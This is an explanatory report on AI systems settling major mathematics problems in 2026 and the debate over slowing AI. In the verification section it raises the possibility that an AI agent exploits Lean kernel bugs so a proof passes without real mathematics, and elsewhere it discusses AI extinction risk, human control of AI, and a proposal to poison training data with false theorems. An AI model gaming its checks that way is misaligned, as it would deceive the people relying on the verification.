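# Should frontier AI be slowed for the sake of human research, and would that be anti-intellectual?

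## What happened in 2026, and what would slowing AI mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. For years, people who wanted them to slow down mainly cited safety. A different reason emerged in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some that specialists had spent their whole careers on, and many researchers asked what would be left for people to discover. The questions are whether anyone should slow AI for that reason, and whether doing so would be anti-intellectual, that is, whether it would keep out new knowledge in the name of protecting intellectual life.

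### The results of 2026

The run began in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had guessed that, for points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on interviews at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians, found many mathematicians still fairly relaxed. They expected to hand over the routine work and move on to something harder, as the profession had done with calculators and computer algebra.

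That expectation became harder to hold in the autumn. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out about a dozen that could each have been the result of the year in some area. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that a certain kind of constraint puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. If the conjecture is true, many practical optimisation problems are also hard to solve approximately.

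A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, released by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The hypothesis concerns whether the zeros of a particular function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected density. Three days later Anthropic proved that VP≠VNP, and OpenAI posted its own proof later the same day. This problem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and the question was whether this change makes it enormously harder to compute. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it does, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power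 of the table's size.

Most of these are machine discoveries, meaning new results whose main ideas come from an AI system, but the human share varies. On the same day as the VP≠VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that they then checked, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

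### Certified before anyone understands it

A proof in a journal is written for human readers, so it skips steps that an expert can fill in, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. Lean's kernel, a small trusted component, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking this doesn't require knowing why the step was taken, so a proof can pass before anyone understands it. The software engineer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that "once the statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant".

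Because of that condition, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's notation is so flexible that a user could redefine the whole numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Experts had long ago written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and vetted it there. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the communities around Lean certified it within a day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: that the statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that the code proves exactly that statement, and that separate checking programs accept the proof. Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged the work as it happened in *Verification files for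 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without error, and one independently written checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof.

The proof went through many checkers because the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel during 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to, but built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. After all these checks, the chance of error is far below what a journal would tolerate.

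Lean code was a weaker guarantee for the October release. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. According to a further passage, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, 290 theorems have code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the code always covered the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

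None of this supplies understanding, by which I mean nothing more exotic than grasping why a result holds and how it connects to others.

 

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". According to Aaronson, people had understood almost none of the October proofs when they came out. Experts do not always take long to understand an AI proof, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier one, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, that human experts had already worked through by mid-October.

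### The Navier–Stokes case

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. They relate the fluid's acceleration to pressure, internal friction (viscosity) and any outside force. Friction tends to smooth the motion, and the open question was whether it always keeps the motion smooth.

OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves that for any positive viscosity, there is a smooth outside force, confined to a limited region and a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time 1 while its total energy stays finite. One can choose any flow and use the equations to calculate the force it requires, but if the flow's speed becomes unbounded, the force normally does too. The proof therefore has to find a flow in which the huge terms cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

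The flow is a vortex that narrows as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100, so the core gets thinner relative to its height. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). Its energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy, because less and less fluid is moving that fast. In a ring around the core, the balance fails and the required force would grow without bound. The proof adds rapid ripples to the ring, which draw their strength from the vortex and carry momentum in the way needed to cancel the unbounded part of the force.

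Some experts dislike the result's use of an outside force. The official problem allows four alternative answers, and two of them permit such a force. According to Scientific American, the problem as written is solved, but many experts picture it without the force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted an AI-aided proof meant to close this gap. Shaw (2026) reported in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* that the Lean certificate was still to come.

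OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found it 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model needed 17 more hours to put the argument into Lean. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages during the effort. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), while Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) gives a figure of at least about $15 million. The proof is 166 pages long, and a week after its release Aaronson doubted that any human had read and understood it.

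Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the written paper. This would not undermine the theorem, since Lean checks its own version from start to finish, but mathematicians who study the paper would be studying an argument that Lean did not check.

Diego Córdoba in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid the groundwork, spending years on a method most specialists were not using. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, which together produce a breakdown. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that slow, large-scale motion amplifies small, rapid corrections until they take over, and the step then repeats at a finer scale. By 2023 the pair had a breakdown for a version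 of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The outside force they used was too rough to meet the prize conditions, and the remaining problem was to make it smooth.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working together in a private capacity, overcame that obstacle for the Euler equations in August with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. They announced the result late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. What happened in between is disputed.

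Buckmaster said that OpenAI heard of their progress and then put its resources into the neighbouring problem. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI did so after learning that the two were using a specific method. He and Alpöge felt forced to publish before they had made their papers readable, and he apologised for one of them, calling it "AI slop". He had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and asked whether the company's model had access to them. He said OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told him no, but did not answer when asked about training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

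OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its work. It says its researchers heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then tried their new model on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents every variant of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. According to the company, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler result with an outside force, says it offered a joint announcement, and does not intend to claim the prize.

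The published papers do not settle the matter. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu state in their paper that it extends a result of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The 16 references in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper include neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the pair's work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have used that work without citing it, or they may have found a separate route. Whoever was first, the race led two mathematicians to publish their argument before they had made it readable, as they had wanted to. Shaw reports that they rushed again in November because of "last time".

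### What slowing could mean

Proposals to restrain AI vary widely in what they would stop. A mild measure is for a company to hold back results it already has. OpenAI could have kept its proof private until Buckmaster and Alpöge had finished rewriting theirs, without making its model less capable. A stronger measure is for a company, a funder or a government to limit the use of AI within one field, perhaps by reserving certain open problems for people or by asking for a readable explanation before anyone announces a result. Both are forms of targeted restraint, which limits how people use AI or release its results in a field of research without limiting general capabilities.

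Slowing AI, strictly speaking, means deliberately delaying the growth of its capabilities. The obvious target is training, the process that produces a new model. A rule might cap the computing power used in a training run or require a wait between models. OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof only on 28 August, so even a short wait would probably have prevented an announcement in September. But limits on training don't affect models that already exist. The work on the network method, for example, used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, which is open to the public.

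In a pause, growth stops for a time, and the effect depends greatly on who takes part. If Anthropic alone had held back on 23 November, the world would still have had OpenAI's proof of VP≠VNP that evening. A general pause would have to cover every developer able to build a stronger model. Companies might adopt any of these measures voluntarily, or governments might impose them. OpenAI ended its September announcement by saying that its aims "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", but it did not specify those choices.

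### Why slow it, and what "discovery" means

Public argument mixes three reasons for restraint, and researchers' own declarations often do too. One is to protect human research, meaning inquiry in which people find, understand and pass on the results, with or without tools. Tao told the July congress that mathematics was very close to having a major result that is proved and verified but that no human can explain. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett quotes him on "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

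A separate concern is safety, where people fear what very capable systems might do if they cannot be controlled. A solved Millennium problem matters here mainly as evidence of how capable the systems have become. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, announced at the same congress that he was joining OpenAI's safety team and said he wanted to steer others towards such work. Another concern is social effects, such as lost jobs and students who no longer know what to train for. Sutherland told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions.

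These reasons support different measures, so an argument based on one can't simply be reused for another. Someone who cares only about human research might be satisfied with targeted restraint in mathematics, which would not make a dangerous model safer or protect an accountant's job. A general pause adopted for safety would give mathematicians some relief as a side effect, but it would also delay medical work that is unrelated to their complaint.

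People also appeal to human discovery in two opposite ways in this debate. Those who want AI to go slower often treat discovery as a human activity that rapid AI progress could destroy. *Understanding AI* recalls a warning from the mathematician William Thurston, who early in his career proved many striking theorems in one area but explained them poorly. Other mathematicians left the area, and it died. If machines prove theorems across mathematics and explain them poorly, there may be no one left who wants to enter the field or can teach newcomers.

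People who want AI to go faster usually use "discovery" to mean the thing found. They worry that slowing AI would delay theorems and cures, which might then come too late for someone. Some mathematicians share their enthusiasm. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagined a library holding a proof of every theorem, with guides to explain the proofs, and thought mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work".

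The Navier–Stokes proof fits both descriptions. We now know something about fluids that nobody knew in August, but the two people who had spent years on the approach did not get to finish it. Proving more theorems would not satisfy someone who objects to that, though a patient waiting for a treatment has little reason to care who discovers it.

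## What have researchers asked for?

Thousands of mathematicians signed public statements about AI in 2026, but most of the signatures went to two that do not ask anyone to slow AI down. A few researchers have asked colleagues to stop proving theorems with AI, and the charge of anti-intellectualism is easier to make against them than against people who only want companies to cite earlier work.

### The Leiden Declaration

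In September 2025 about 60 people from 10 countries, including mathematicians, historians and philosophers, met in Leiden in the Netherlands to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent the next eight months writing a statement and asked other mathematicians to comment on an early draft. The group published the statement on 2 June 2026 as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

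Its authors argue that mathematics rests on a few shared values and that AI now threatens each of them. A proof should show why a result is true, and a named person should answer for it if it is wrong. In principle, anyone should be able to follow the argument without a company's private knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should also choose their own questions. The authors fear that models trained on published work will reproduce ideas without crediting them, and that companies will announce results by press release before anyone can evaluate them. They also expect researchers to drift towards problems that machines handle well.

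They were writing about AI as it stood in May 2026, and part of the text dated quickly. The first danger they listed was plausible arguments that turn out to be wrong, and they advised governments not to believe the industry's hype. By the autumn, the most famous results had passed machine checking, and the problem was instead that correct proofs had arrived before anyone understood them. Their warning that someone has to translate between formal proofs and ordinary mathematics held up better. OpenAI's October release, for example, had mismatches between the code and the paper.

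Most of the declaration is advice, grouped by audience. It advises individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for what they publish, try to find the earlier work behind a machine's answer, and give credit only to people. When choosing a tool, they should ask whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do. If not, they should consider whether keeping to the declaration's values is "worth a delay in obtaining results". This is the closest the declaration comes to asking for slower research, and it concerns one person's choice of software.

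Their advice to professional bodies and funders has more force. These organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any result a machine obtained, and they should insist that results still go through peer review and support public laboratories that do not depend on industry money. Requiring these descriptions would be a form of targeted restraint, but it would bind only those who want a journal's approval or a funder's money, and OpenAI needed neither to put its Navier–Stokes proof on the internet.

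The Leiden declaration asks governments to strengthen authors' legal rights, pay for public computing and regulate the AI industry. It joins others in calling for "significantly increased public oversight", citing military use, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm. It proposes no limit on how capable a model may become. It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. It also acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in those companies' decisions, so these requests depend on the companies' goodwill.

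### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and noted that it grew out of a week's discussion among the signatories. He regretted that there had been no time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had. By 18 September the declaration had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on a forum that four mathematicians run for debate about AI.

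The medallists object to the way AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks, or tests of how good a model is. Mathematicians have long used famous problems as tests too. According to the medallists, solving one used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people could rarely do it without them. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify the ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that wants to demonstrate a model can move on to the next problem as soon as the answer is correct, before any of this has happened. The medallists borrow the term "misalignment" from AI safety, where it usually describes a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and apply it to the companies, whose goals differ from those of mathematicians.

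The Leiden text had already offered an explanation in June for why companies would pick mathematics for this purpose. Formal proofs can be checked without a human, so a developer can generate huge numbers of problems and use the results as feedback in training. Developers also hope that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. If this is right, a company that agreed to leave famous problems alone might still train on mathematics, and the medallists' complaint about benchmarks would cover only part of how companies use the subject.

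The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. They add that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite the work they rely on. Their only request is that mathematicians, companies and society address these issues urgently. They do not ask for a pause, a limit on training or a ban on using AI to prove theorems. They write that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

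A company could meet much of the complaint by holding back each result until it had a readable account with proper citations. The medallists do not propose this or any other specific remedy. Leaving the remedy open probably made it easier for 7,000 people to sign, since they did not have to agree on one. But it also gives companies nothing definite to accept or refuse, and lets critics attribute to the medallists whatever demand is easiest to attack. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied within days that the objections "will not age well", and Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, explained in a post of 17 September why he had not signed (Gowers 2026, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*).

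### The Royal Society letter

The Royal Society is the United Kingdom's science academy. On 16 September, five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 of its Fellows and Foreign Members, all mathematicians, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what this means for humanity and civilisation. The medallists' declaration was about what companies do to mathematics. Someone who thinks AI should advance as fast as possible could agree with all of it, but could not sign the letter to Nurse.

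The letter's signatories cite mathematics as evidence. They observe that within three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). The letter followed warnings by AI executives, who had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%.

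In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) notes that people often dismiss talk of extinction as an old scare or as company hype. Executives do have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Green argues that mathematicians are in a good position to answer because they can see the speed of progress for themselves. The signatories accordingly state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao, also a Fellow, supports the letter but was not eligible to sign it because of past collaborations with the industry.

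The letter is much better evidence of how fast AI capabilities are rising than of how likely extinction is. People who have spent decades on a subject can judge how hard an open question was, and they have no product to sell, so their word on capabilities deserves a lot of weight. The chance of extinction depends on whether people can control such systems and on what the systems would do if control failed, and expertise in number theory or geometry gives no special insight into either.

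Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) describes the signatories' call for the Royal Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. A Ukrainian summary, Kovalenko's *Mathematicians Speak of an Emergency Threat from AI* (2026), adds that the Society should use its authority to press this assessment on the government and the media. The Society has no power over what companies train, so even if it agreed, ministers would still have to decide whether an emergency called for a pause, a treaty, a licensing system or something milder.

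Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the following day, and Luckhurst reports that another 500 mathematicians endorsed it after it went out. The Society responded with a conference, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened on 29 October. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. About 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters and at least 700 more joined online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened the day by saying that mathematics might be entering a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

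The Society published a summary of its mathematics meeting on 16 November. Its description of the event, quoted in Richard DeMillo's Number 10 post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), mentions the use of AI in discovery and in checking proofs, the continuing importance of human understanding, and the effects on publishing, recognition and early-career researchers. These are close to the concerns of the Leiden Declaration. The description refers to rapidly advancing capabilities but not to extinction, an emergency or slowing AI, although the mathematicians had written to the Society about AI's effect on humanity.

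### Refusal, a moratorium and a pause

A doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, who writes as Tasmin, thinks the Leiden Declaration is sensible but does not go far enough. Tasmin wrote *Mathematicians need to act* in response to the news that OpenAI's Astra model had proved that a nonsofic group exists. Groups describe symmetry, and a nonsofic group is one that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Mathematicians had believed for about 15 years that such groups existed but had been unable to prove it. OpenAI announced nine other results at the same time, and the computing for all ten cost about $2,000 at the company's prices.

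At that point, Tasmin demanded that mathematicians decide together how their field uses AI. If a field had worked on a famous conjecture for 80 years and 60% of its members wanted to try AI on it, Tasmin wrote, there would be nothing wrong with going ahead, much as astronomers pool their money for a telescope. But until the profession had agreed on norms, Tasmin argued, mathematicians should not ask a model for a new theorem, work for AI companies, even unpaid, or accept free subscriptions.

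Part of the worry behind this is practical. Tasmin was working on a result with a proof strategy that another person would need three to six months and about 70 pages to carry out, so telling a colleague about it carried little risk. But a frontier model might write up the same result for about $200, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Tasmin also asks why it would be wrong to use a model to finish a proof before a rival who is working without one, given that ordinary competition between mathematicians is acceptable. Tasmin doesn't settle the question, but thinks mathematicians should avoid doing this for now.

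A later essay, Tasmin's *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, is stricter. It calls for a continuing moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems and for a boycott of AI companies, and it supports a global pause on AI. In a footnote, Tasmin withdraws the idea of letting a field vote to use AI, saying it now seems unethical as well as impractical. Tasmin had first argued for a collective choice that might have gone either way, but now argues that mathematicians should refuse to use AI.

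Tasmin gives three arguments for refusal. The first is that people understand mathematics best when they make it themselves. Mathematicians who only read machine proofs would be like people studying a dead language, who can read it but hardly ever speak it, and many would leave the profession. The labour argument is that companies trained their models on mathematicians' work, and those models now threaten mathematicians' jobs. The ethical argument is that companies are recklessly trying to build systems that outperform people at every cognitive task, and each important theorem that a mathematician proves with a company's models helps that effort by adding to the company's prestige and share value.

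Tasmin takes most seriously the objection that a ban on AI would itself reduce human understanding, since mathematicians would learn less about mathematics than they could have. One possible reply is that few people would care about the extra theorems if the profession had emptied out. Tasmin thinks it more honest to concede that refusing AI would slow mathematical progress, and to rest the case on the ethical argument. A mathematician who shares Tasmin's love of understanding but trusts the AI companies therefore has a much weaker reason to join the moratorium.

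Tasmin does not accept that the delay would do the public much harm, arguing that taxpayers benefit from mathematicians chiefly because they teach and explain, and that very few pure theorems affect anyone outside the field. Though critical of AI in mathematics, Tasmin does not want researchers in every field to give it up. The earlier essay borrows an example from a friend, Marcel Goh, about a doctor who can diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, with an AI tool. Tasmin agrees with Goh that the doctor would be wrong not to use it.

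Tasmin argued that AI companies need mathematicians to check their proofs, write them up and lend them prestige. The first part of that claim became weaker in the autumn, when programs did most of the checking of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. People still vetted the formal statements and advised OpenAI on its October release. If they had boycotted that work, the announcements would have been less credible and harder to read, but the models would still have found the proofs.

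Tasmin grants that people could cheat, that some countries might not take part and that the whole programme is unlikely to succeed, but still lists ways mathematicians might put pressure on companies, from keeping new work out of training data to demanding payment for it. One is to publish faulty mathematics on purpose to spoil the models. This is hard to reconcile with Tasmin's complaint elsewhere in the essay that careless AI output is polluting the mathematical literature, because human readers would have to sort through the false theorems too.

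Max Weinreich, another mathematician, has focused on university departments. According to Maier's *The Line in the Sand* (2026), Weinreich's essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* rejects the view that mathematics is merely a set of problems to solve. In a passage that Tasmin quotes, Weinreich wants every department to set up a committee on AI use. Departments could reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions, and adopt policies against AI in student work. The aim is for human mathematicians to survive, at least as a minority. Colleagues could still use AI, although they would be at a disadvantage for certain jobs.

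### How far researchers disagree

Signature counts are a poor guide to opinion because they record only the people who agreed, and many of the same people may have signed more than one statement. The medallists' declaration does not propose slowing AI, so its 7,000 signatures don't show support for a slowdown. The Leiden authors describe their colleagues' reactions as enthusiasm, intimidation, indifference and concern. This split was visible well before the Navier–Stokes announcement, in the August headline of Allison (2026), *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*.

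Some critics welcome the technology. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter written for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Marco Gualtieri (2026) of the University of Toronto hopes that language models will help mathematicians to run experiments, check proofs and overcome narrow specialisation. Gualtieri criticises the companies, which in this account want to privatise scientific research and sell it back by subscription. If ownership is the problem, publicly run models would address it more directly than slowing AI would. The Leiden authors' proposals for public laboratories and computing take a similar approach.

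Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University is more concerned with control. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) accepts that machines may work faster than people, as cars travel faster than people can run, but argues that they must not go faster than people can steer. Loh expects the work of controlling AI to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. The argument about control would justify slowing AI only when people were not keeping up with it.

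Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who turned to AI safety, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in early September. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than any theory mathematicians could supply. Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel though he is less concerned than Tsimerman, and until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. Someone can therefore decline to sign a protest on behalf of mathematics and still want mathematicians to work on the risks of AI.

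Younger researchers have the most to lose. Tasmin reports that fellow doctoral students overwhelmingly expect to leave if using AI becomes the normal way to do research and working conditions get worse. These conversations come from one person's circle, so they can't show how common the feeling is. But they suggest that established professors who sign declarations may have different reasons from researchers who still need a first permanent job.

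Researchers outside mathematics appear here mainly as people the mathematicians hope to speak for. The Leiden text offers solidarity to other researchers and to the creative professions, and the medallists describe mathematics as an early case of a threat to all intellectual work. The comparison is plausible where training and judgement matter as much as the final product. It may be weaker where the product is a treatment, as Tasmin's agreement about the doctor suggests. A computer also can't confirm a claim about a living cell the way Lean confirms a proof, so laboratory sciences may have more time before they face the same flood of certified results.

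### Who asks for what

Few of these requests would make AI capabilities grow more slowly.

| Who | Main request | Kind of slowing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Disclosure, credit, human explanations, public oversight | None; some results might wait for an explanation | Human research, plus social harms |
| Fields medallists' declaration | Urgent attention to the conflict between companies' goals and mathematicians' | None | Human research |
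| Royal Society letter | A public declaration of emergency, pressed on government and media | Concerns the overall pace of AI | Safety |
| Weinreich | Departmental committees; posts and credit for AI-free work | Targeted restraint | Human research |
| Tasmin | A moratorium on new theorems from AI, a boycott and a global pause | Targeted restraint and a general pause | Human research, labour and the dangers of AI |
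| Gualtieri | Resistance to the privatisation of research | None | Public control of science |
| Loh | AI no faster than people can steer | Conditional | Human control |
| Tsimerman | More safety research; sees a treaty as more effective | General, by treaty | Safety |

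## How have disputes over public science funding shaped attitudes to AI?

Several of these requests, including the Leiden call for public computing, depend on public money. But in the United States, home of the leading AI companies, the White House and Congress argued through 2025 and 2026 over how much to spend on science. Public support for American mathematicians shrank just as AI companies began doing mathematics. The cuts probably affected how mathematicians there see AI, though this is hard to show.

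### Grants ended, suspended or never made

Most of the dispute concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research across the sciences. In spring 2025 it ended many grants early, especially those on diversity and misinformation. By 21 May it had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Almost half were for science and mathematics education. Research in mathematics lost relatively little in this round. *NSF Summary*, a separate tally by Grant Witness, a project that tracks lost grants, lists only 30 in the mathematical and physical sciences, worth $6.4 million.

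Work on AI was not protected from funding cuts. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder had lost a grant for research on AI literacy, which Fiesler had thought was "totally safe".

Mathematics funding was hit harder that summer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 July the Justice Department announced that UCLA had violated federal civil rights law, in a dispute over antisemitism, and several agencies suspended its grants. *Statement from UC President James B. Milliken on UCLA research grant suspensions* put the suspended and at-risk money at $584 million. NSF's share was about $90 million, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*. NSF (2025) told a federal court that it had acted because of the university's conduct, not because of the grants' content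 on diversity. The suspension therefore stopped research regardless of subject, including five grants in mathematical analysis and six from Robust Intelligence, an NSF programme for AI research.

One of the suspended grants was Terence Tao's, which paid for his graduate students' research and travel and a month of his own summer work. Tao was more worried about UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), which brings mathematicians together with engineers and industry. NSF had given preliminary approval for five more years of funding, then cut off all the institute's money, including what it had not yet spent. Private donations kept it running until the end of the year (Tao, 2025, *I'm an award-winning mathematician. Trump just cut my funding*). On 12 August a federal judge ordered NSF to restore UCLA's grants, and it did, but NBC News reported that IPAM's long-term future was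 still uncertain because NSF provided almost all its funding. The institute was still holding workshops in September 2026.

The main change in 2026 was that NSF made far fewer new grants. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reports that NSF made 10,937 awards in the 2024 fiscal year, 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, a fall of 43% in two years. NSF ended the 2026 fiscal year in September with more than $1 billion unspent. A spokesman said the agency had carried money over for priorities that match the administration's. In April 2026, NSF also suspended 18 existing grants at Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding (Ross, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, 2026).

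The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, managed to spend their entire budget of around $34 billion for outside researchers. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast shows how much depends on the restrictions Congress writes into spending bills.

### What the president proposed and what Congress passed

President Trump twice proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first proposal and cut the budget by only 3%, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Congress has not yet settled the budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The figures below combine official figures with those from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, AIP and McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*.

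| NSF budget | 2026 fiscal year | 2027 fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.9 billion | $4.0 billion, plus $0.9 billion for an icebreaker |
| House bill | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Senate bill | $9.0 billion | A modest increase on 2026 |
| Passed by Congress | $8.75 billion | Undecided; deadline 11 December |

According to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the second proposal would cut the number of new research grants from an estimated 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100, and an applicant's chance of getting one from 18% to 7%. NSF would support about 13,000 graduate students instead of 40,200. The directorate that covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy would lose 67% of its budget, and its spending on research, as opposed to facilities and education, would fall by 75% to $273 million. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker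 for NSF*, notes that the request revives other ideas that Congress had also rejected the year before.

Congress's own budgets were less generous to basic science than the totals suggest. NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that its newer technology directorate grew by 46% while six traditional research directorates lost $860 million between them. The technology directorate's growth accounts for only about a third of those losses, and the directorate planned to spend only $113 million of its $618 million on AI in 2025, so these figures give little support to a mathematician who suspects that AI took the money.

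### Money for AI in science

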